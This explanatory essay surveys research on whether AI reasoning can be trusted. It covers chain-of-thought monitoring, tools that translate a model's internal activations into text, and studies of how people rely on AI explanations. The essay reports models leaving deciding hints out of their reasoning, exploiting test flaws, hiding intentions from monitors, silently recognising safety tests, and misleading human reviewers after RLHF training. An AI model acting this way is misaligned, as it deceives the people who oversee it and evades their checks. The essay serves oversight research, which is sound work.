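Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as a monitor to detect tailored answers. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this improvement over guessing came from the answers themselves. Also showing the monitor the chain of thought added one or two percentage points when the cue was in a user message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

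The study does not prove that the model's account is false in the unrecorded cases. The model might pick up a file's tone without making a decision, in which case it had none to record. But the omission could still matter to a doctor whose system fetches a referral letter in which a senior colleague calls the patient's mole harmless. If the pattern extends to medical opinions, the chain of thought is less likely to reveal the colleague's influence than if the doctor had typed the opinion herself.

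### Four things that "transparent" can mean

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often make claims about a chain of thought that differ from what they have proved. They distinguish four properties.

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Access to the text |
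| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the output? | Tests of the activations, including changes to them |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |
| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple rule |

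Companies often show users a summary of a model's chain of thought instead of the original. A summary can leave out the hesitations and changes of direction that would help a reader judge the model's confidence, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

In their security case study, Li and colleagues gave models 200 pieces of computer code and asked whether each had a vulnerability. They could tell from the activations of a small DeepSeek model whether its text contained certain reasoning steps. When they removed a pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by rating every analysis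 "correct".

The jury was too generous to analyses that read well, labelling only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect across three models. In one case, the model wrote that certain hidden characters would make a program underestimate how much memory it needed. All the jurors accepted this, but a human expert with the same materials rejected it. The problem could not arise because the functions involved all stop at the same character. Two human raters agreed moderately with each other, while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

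Li and colleagues infer that a monitor can fail for reasons other than unfaithful text. The jury's failure supports this, because the jury had enough information to check each analysis without trusting the model's account. The evidence that the text was faithful is much weaker. Removing random patterns changed 5 to 11 verdicts, not far below 15, and a program that read only the text could identify the reasoning steps about as well as one that read the activations. The jury did slightly better than the simple rule when it only had to separate "correct" from everything else, though the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors.

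Their other case study used the professor hint. A monitor with access to the correct answers correctly classified all 22 cases by whether the hint had changed the model's answer. A rule that ignored the chain of thought would have done equally well, because every changed answer matched the hint and every unchanged answer was correct. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the hint's effect failed. The chains of thought mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases the researchers examined, but a mention doesn't establish that the model used the hint in the way it described.

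The case studies show that success at one of the four tasks is poor evidence of success at another. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about a chain of thought to list the links the claim depends on, from computation to text to output to monitor, and to mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their evidence would justify a university using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a professor in similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer.

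### An unreliable explanation can still be useful

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that chains of thought can mislead readers and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". According to Li and colleagues, Barez's team surveyed papers on chain of thought and found that about a quarter treated it as evidence of interpretability. The share was higher in medicine and in research on autonomous systems, where a wrong explanation can do the most harm. Barez and colleagues still want people to consider chains of thought, but with additional checks, such as experiments on what causes the answer.

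Korbak and colleagues want to catch a model that intends to misbehave, which doesn't require a complete account of its reasoning. Models that exploit flaws in a test have often written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, which a monitor can spot more easily than the flaw itself. The most dangerous plans would probably be long and complicated, so a model might have to work them out in writing. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

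These positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI, signed both papers. Monitoring a model's chain of thought can be useful even if the model writes down a bad intention only some of the time, though finding none doesn't prove that the model has none. The disagreement matters more for the proposal that AI systems should explain their conclusions so that people can keep pace. A doctor who wants to learn what the model noticed about a mole needs the chain of thought to include that particular observation, and in the hint experiments the models often left out the factor that decided their answer.

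Monitoring a model's chain of thought for warning signs may stop working. Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought drift away from readable English, since a reward for correct answers doesn't require legible reasoning. Developers might also train the chain of thought to look acceptable, which could teach a model to hide its intentions rather than change them. Even training only the final answer can have this effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the chain of thought. New designs might let models do more of their reasoning in activations rather than text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives badly specified rewards as another cause.

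They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise called this visibility into a model's reasoning fragile and recommended common standards for measuring it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a model score how readable a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. It also advises against training models to improve those scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

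### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in its system card, the safety document published with the model (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). OpenAI also reported that Astra could do many more tasks without any chain of thought and was substantially better at controlling what it wrote there when it did use one. Journalists reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more reasoning between written words. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

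The argument that dangerous plans must appear in a model's written reasoning depends on models being unable to work without that reasoning, and Astra can work without it more often than its predecessors. Astra can also control what it writes there, but this doesn't mean that it uses that ability to deceive anyone.

Other developers' reports are mixed. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the chain of thought legible and informative. Anthropic also raised concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. There is evidence that monitoring is still useful. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. However, this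 is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and nobody can now test the claim.

Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that "no leading developer reports a comprehensive faithfulness suite". They think developers need several tests because each detects a different failure. Planting hints in the prompt reveals reasons that a model composed to fit an answer it had already settled on. Altering the chain of thought reveals text that allows the model to do more computation but doesn't describe that computation. Rewording the chain of thought reveals information hidden in the choice of words. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some faithfulness results, but they use different methods, so outsiders can't compare the results. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports, though its researchers have published on the subject.

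How much the chain of thought helps a monitor is the only one of Davies and Bearman's five indicators that all three companies fully report. Outsiders mostly have to take the figures on trust, because they can't repeat the tests without the original reasoning text. Companies have reasons to withhold that text, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving approved evaluators access to it, along with enough detail about a model's design to show whether the model still needs to reason in writing. They hope that publishing such results will embarrass companies that let monitorability decline, but note that OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra and released the model anyway.

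## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

A language model can leave the deciding factor out of its chain of thought, but that factor must have affected its activations. Researchers have therefore trained other models to describe activations in ordinary language. If the descriptions were accurate, a doctor could learn that a diagnosis depended on surgical ink even if the system never mentioned it.

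A description of a model's activation is hard to check, because the activation is a list of thousands of numbers and there is no reference that gives their meanings. One way to check it is to translate the description back into numbers and compare them with the original.

### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied this idea to Anthropic's Claude models. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then tries to restore it, and here the compressed form is English text. The method has four steps:

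1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a new list of numbers.
4. A program measures the distance between the new list and the original. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that led to a small one.

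The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. A fresh copy writes nonsense when given an activation, because it has never received one as input. So Claude Opus 4.5 first read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer then learned to write these guesses when given the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The four-step procedure started only after this training.

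They score the result by the share of variance it explains. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations. A reconstructor that always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on Claude's guesses, and the four-step procedure raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

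### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve a sum with a calculating tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that result. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A different technique, which traces the influence of one part of a network on another, also found the early calculation.

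An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected that in some training examples the question had been translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions mentioned Russian without anyone asking about it, whereas an engineer who can only test her own guesses would have had to think of it first.

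The researchers also looked for signs that the model had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

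Nobody can directly verify when the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the percentages changed as expected. They generally fell when the researchers rewrote the test questions to look like ordinary requests, and they rose or fell when the researchers strengthened or weakened an activation pattern associated with being tested. But in a test of whether the model would attempt blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. So the percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but not for estimating how often the model recognises a test.

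In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes, because its training had led it to believe that the programs scoring its answers gave higher scores to such behaviour. With the verbalizer, the auditor found this motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This was an improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. When the auditor could search the documents that had taught the model about the scoring programs, searching worked well and the verbalizer added nothing.

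Reading activations this way is also slow. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and someone has to choose which parts to read.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. When Claude completed a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the verbalizer referred to someone "wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention.

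Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements in the descriptions were true more often when they concerned the general theme than when they concerned names and quotations, and that even the false ones usually had something to do with the text. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

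The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstruction score rose considerably. If the score measured truthfulness, false statements should have become rarer. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which statements in a given description were false. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one smaller model, reports that most of the names in that model's descriptions were false. Adding a reward for names that occurred in the text made the descriptions more truthful while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. This evidence is weak because the reward only checked for exact matches, but it also suggests that a verbalizer can score well whether or not its details are true.

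A reader can catch these mistakes by comparing the description with the original text, but she has no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning, which are what she wanted from the description.

### Why a good score does not settle the meaning

The score depends only on how well the reconstructor turns the description back into the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "harbour" whenever an activation carried a pattern for ragged edges, and the reconstructor learned to turn "harbour" back into that pattern. The score could be perfect, but a dermatologist would learn nothing from the description. In early experiments without the training on Claude's guesses, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up.

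Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It doesn't rule out a word that consistently means something slightly different from what a person would take it to mean, since the French word could carry the same private meaning.

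The verbalizer can also score well by quoting the original passage. The reconstructor consists of the lower layers of the same model, so it can process the quoted passage again and arrive at a similar activation. The description would be true but wouldn't show which part of the passage mattered. The researchers saw some quoting, though a description is too short to repeat the model's entire input.

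A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add a sensible guess to what the activation contains. For example, it might receive a pattern for only "skin" and "urgent" and write that the model suspects melanoma. The factor that decided the answer could also be in the 30% of the variance that a score of 0.7 leaves unexplained.

Even an accurate description may mention something the network doesn't use. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He found 15 internal features that each responded strongly to a particular name. With all 15 disabled, the model still completed 98% of the sentences correctly, so it evidently didn't need them.

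The best way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. At the end of the couplet's first line, the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited this text, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, the habit with a house and the carrots with cheese. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were incoherent. The experiment shows that this description captured something that influenced the next line, but a reader would need a similar experiment for each statement she wanted to rely on.

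### Putting questions to an activation

A verbalizer determines which topics it describes, so it may omit the one a doctor cares about. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is this person's tone formal?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for four models and tested how well they could answer questions unlike those in their training.

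The oracle reads a question with some placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes it as long as the oracle's own activation. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples whose answers they already knew. These included questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

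Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that kept secrets. In one task, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In another, a model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier tools. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than having the model continue a message beginning "The secret is", a method that doesn't use activations.

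The researchers also trained models on facts about imaginary people, then prompted them with only a person's name. The oracles for publicly available models correctly produced a fact, such as the person's favourite food, from the resulting activations about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Those facts were in the weights and not in the prompt, so the oracles were doing more than recovering the prompt's text.

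A question can also suggest its own answer. If a doctor asks whether the network detected ink, the oracle may answer yes because ink is a plausible thing to detect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by up to ten percentage points. They found an oracle's fabrications harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because the oracle could fit them to the question.

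### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider can?

Nisbett and Wilson counted a person's report as self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than a stranger's guess. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied much the same test to language models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a copy of a model and, separately, a different model to predict the results of experiments on the original, then compared their accuracy.

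One experiment starts with the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of the model's activations with those it produces for "Rome is the capital of", and see whether its answer changes from France to Italy. In another, a hint test, they remove "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question and see whether the answer changes. The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions about the model Qwen3-8B.

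| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen, trained to explain | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, a different model, trained to explain | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The trained copy did better than the outsider on both tasks, but training made a much larger difference than being a copy. Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers. This low figure fits the earlier finding that models rarely mention the hints they use, and the improvement from training suggests that they can learn to report them. The questions had one-word answers, so the result may not extend to long chains of reasoning.

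A third task casts doubt on the idea that a model has special access to its own internal states. The explainers had to describe what kinds of text activate a given internal feature of one version of Llama. A copy of that version scored 76 out of 100, but two closely related versions scored 77. Qwen scored 70, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers matched its activations to the smaller model's. Li and colleagues conclude that explainers do better when their activations resemble those of the model they explain. If so, a model has an advantage over dissimilar models in explaining itself, but closely related models may explain it equally well.

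An oracle trains mostly on questions about what the model has read, so it learns to report what an activation contains. Li and colleagues' explainers for the Paris and hint tasks instead train on what changed the model's output, which is closer to what a faithful explanation requires. Anyone who doubts an explainer's prediction can run the experiment to check it. But the explainers learn only from effects that researchers already know how to measure, so they would probably not help much with a factor that no existing experiment can detect. The explanation also comes from a trained copy of the model, while the original is unchanged.

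### When to believe an oracle

An oracle's answers are just as fluent when it is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested several methods for detecting guesses on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words, four oracles and 6,000 answers per method for each oracle. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so an uninformative method scores 50%.

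| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Right answer gets the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| The probability the oracle gives to each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The oracles' written confidence scores were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Yet the oracles evidently had useful information about their own reliability, because agreement among repeated answers was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was right. In one example, an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, but the repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

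Scoring a list of candidates worked best and produced many more right answers. When the oracles answered freely, they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even on questions where scoring the list often produced the right word. But an auditor can only use a list if she already suspects the answers on it. To find a motive she doesn't suspect, she needs free answers, and Torrielli and colleagues cite a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free answers were too generic to check.

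Confidence scores can't reveal a subject that an oracle has learned not to report. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret would make it a specialist. They gave each model one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

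The oracle's own activations still contained enough information for a simple classifier to identify the word, and undoing the training in some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle mostly missed "leaf" but was much better at finding "moon". A likely reason is that "leaf" was present throughout that oracle's training and so never helped it tell one answer from another. The study covers one small model and five words, and the effect was weaker for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret.

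Even so, this is a problem for auditors, because they may train a reader on the model they distrust. If that model has the same bad habit in every conversation, the reader could learn to ignore it. This does not always happen. Anthropic's verbalizer for the model with a hidden motive began as a copy of that model and could still reveal the motive. Auditors could reduce the risk by also using a reader trained on an earlier version of the model.

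### What a model is ready to say

People can describe some of what their brains are doing, such as planning a shopping trip, but not how they keep their balance. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, a small part of brain activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Anthropic, argues that language models have something that works similarly.

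The paper introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical table of how much a small change in each input changes each output. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), a blog summary, explains that the lens finds concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern tends to make the word "ink" more likely later, the lens can detect "ink" in that pattern even when the model writes nothing about it. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such representations the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe it as a reportable part of the activity in a band of middle layers. They helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, and the paper was still changing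 as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

This looks like a boundary between explicit and tacit knowledge. The model is ready to put some things into words, but most of its processing influences the answer without being available for report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to one in people, who can describe and control some of their mental activity but not the rest. The comparison concerns what the activity does, and *J-Space*, an outside explainer, points out that the work does not establish whether Claude has experiences.

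The J-space covers only what a model is ready to put into words. A pattern outside it might still have a simple description that an engineer could find with another tool, or it might have none. The large remainder that the model can't report therefore neither supports nor refutes Cheng's claim about a model's valuable knowledge.

A concept's place in the J-space also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A language model might be ready to write "melanoma", and even "ragged edge", without the J-space showing how it weighed the edge against everything else, much as the person in Polanyi's example recognises a face but can't say how. The unmentioned signs of test awareness suggest that a model may also not say something it is ready to say.

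Training can probably also move the boundary. Qwen could hardly predict the effects of changes to its own activations until Li and colleagues trained a copy of it to do so. Similar training might let a model describe more of its processing in words, but it may not work for all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the possibility of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other tools could detect but the model could not put into words. They don't yet know how far this limits their method.

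All of these methods also work best on systems that already use language. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of a network that only sorts photographs of moles cannot produce text. Researchers would have to train a separate language model to interpret the network's activations, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that an explainer so different from the model it explains would do worse. The network may also respond to patterns that dermatologists have no words for. Researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero faced the same problem, and taught the concepts to grandmasters with example positions.

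## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right. Explanations have helped people catch mistakes mainly when they made the answer easy to check. This matters to the dermatologist, who must decide which of the network's diagnoses to doubt.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

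To test whether explanations help, researchers show some people an AI system's answers and others the same answers with explanations, then compare how often each group decides correctly. They also need to count separately how often each group accepts a wrong answer, which is called overreliance, because an explanation should make people more wary when the system is wrong.

Suppose a network classifies 100 moles, 80 of them correctly. A dermatologist reviews its answers without explanations, then reviews a similar batch with explanations.

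| | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts she accepts, out of 80 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong verdicts she rejects, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Moles she gets right, out of 100 | 72 | 79 |

With the explanations, her accuracy rises from 72% to 79%, but she catches only 5 of the network's 20 mistakes, down from 12. The hospital might conclude from the higher accuracy that the explanations work, but she would have scored 80% by accepting all the network's verdicts.

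If the network is right in a share $r$ of cases, and she accepts a share $a$ of its right verdicts and rejects a share $d$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = ra + (1-r)d.$$

With $r = 0.8$, each point she gains on right verdicts makes up for four points she loses on wrong ones. If the network were right about only 40 moles in 100 and she behaved the same way, the explanations would lower her accuracy from 66% to 52%.

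A more informative measure is the gap between how often she accepts right verdicts and how often she accepts wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepts 75% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. With explanations, she accepts 92.5% of right verdicts and 75% of wrong ones, a gap of 17.5 points. So with explanations she agrees with the network more often but is worse at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

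### Explanations that make people agree

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

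Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted phrases that supported the answer, while for the logic questions it was a written argument of one or two sentences. People who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI, which scored 84%.

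With the AI's help, people did better on all three tasks than either they or the AI did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people had learned to distrust it.

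A member of the team prepared the arguments for the logic questions, including those for wrong answers, so bad writing by the AI can't explain the result there. The researchers also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find a better answer when they rightly doubted the AI's, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

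### When an answer becomes cheaper to check

Two members of that team, Fok and Weld, later proposed a reason for such results. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

They compare two explanations that both highlight text. An AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Another AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader would have to read the whole review to find out that the AI is wrong.

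An explanation can make an answer much easier to check. Finding a way through a maze may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check a path that someone else has drawn. However, a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. And if an AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses may likewise gain little from reasons that support only one of them.

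Fok and Weld also compiled results from 29 earlier comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanations allowed checking, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The difference is large, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

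Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test this more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong.

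In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. The path saved the most effort there, because the maze was hard to solve but the path was still fairly easy to follow. When the path was instead written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

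Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. If so, overreliance isn't inevitable, and designers can reduce it by making mistakes easier to see. But the researchers drew the paths themselves, and every wrong path crossed a wall, which everyone could see was against the rules. Explanations of diagnoses seldom contain such clear evidence of a mistake, since even a ragged edge doesn't settle whether a mole is a melanoma.

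Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. A path through a maze, like a mathematical proof, shows that the answer is right, however the AI found it. A faithful explanation may be less useful. If it revealed that surgical ink had raised the network's score, the dermatologist would know to distrust the score, but the mole could still be a melanoma, so she would have to examine it herself. This explanation would be more useful to the engineers, who could correct the network before doctors used it on other patients.

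Accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong is not always a mistake. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, she should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they rely on whoever is more likely to be right. This is a sensible standard for using a very accurate system, but people who always follow the system cannot also guard against its errors.

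### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so the older results about highlighted words might not apply to them. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, since readers can look up a source and can see a contradiction in the text itself.

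Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly older systems. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

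The pattern that Bansal's team found therefore seems to hold for language models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people's average accuracy would rise even if they agreed with every answer. That rise would not show that people had become better at catching the remaining mistakes.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the predicted rating serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. A wrong answer can therefore earn a high rating if it looks correct.

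*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this kind of training affected people's ability to spot errors. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The table gives the percentage of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

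| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that reviewers would probably accept | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading | Answers that chatbot users would probably prefer | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. After the first kind of training, reviewers in the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes before and after the training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

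One question was what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. Before training, it supported this with a vague argument about subscriptions. After training, it made up quotations with precise economic figures, and a reviewer cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less when it defended wrong answers, so reviewers saw fewer of the contradictions that had helped people in Sunnie Kim's experiment.

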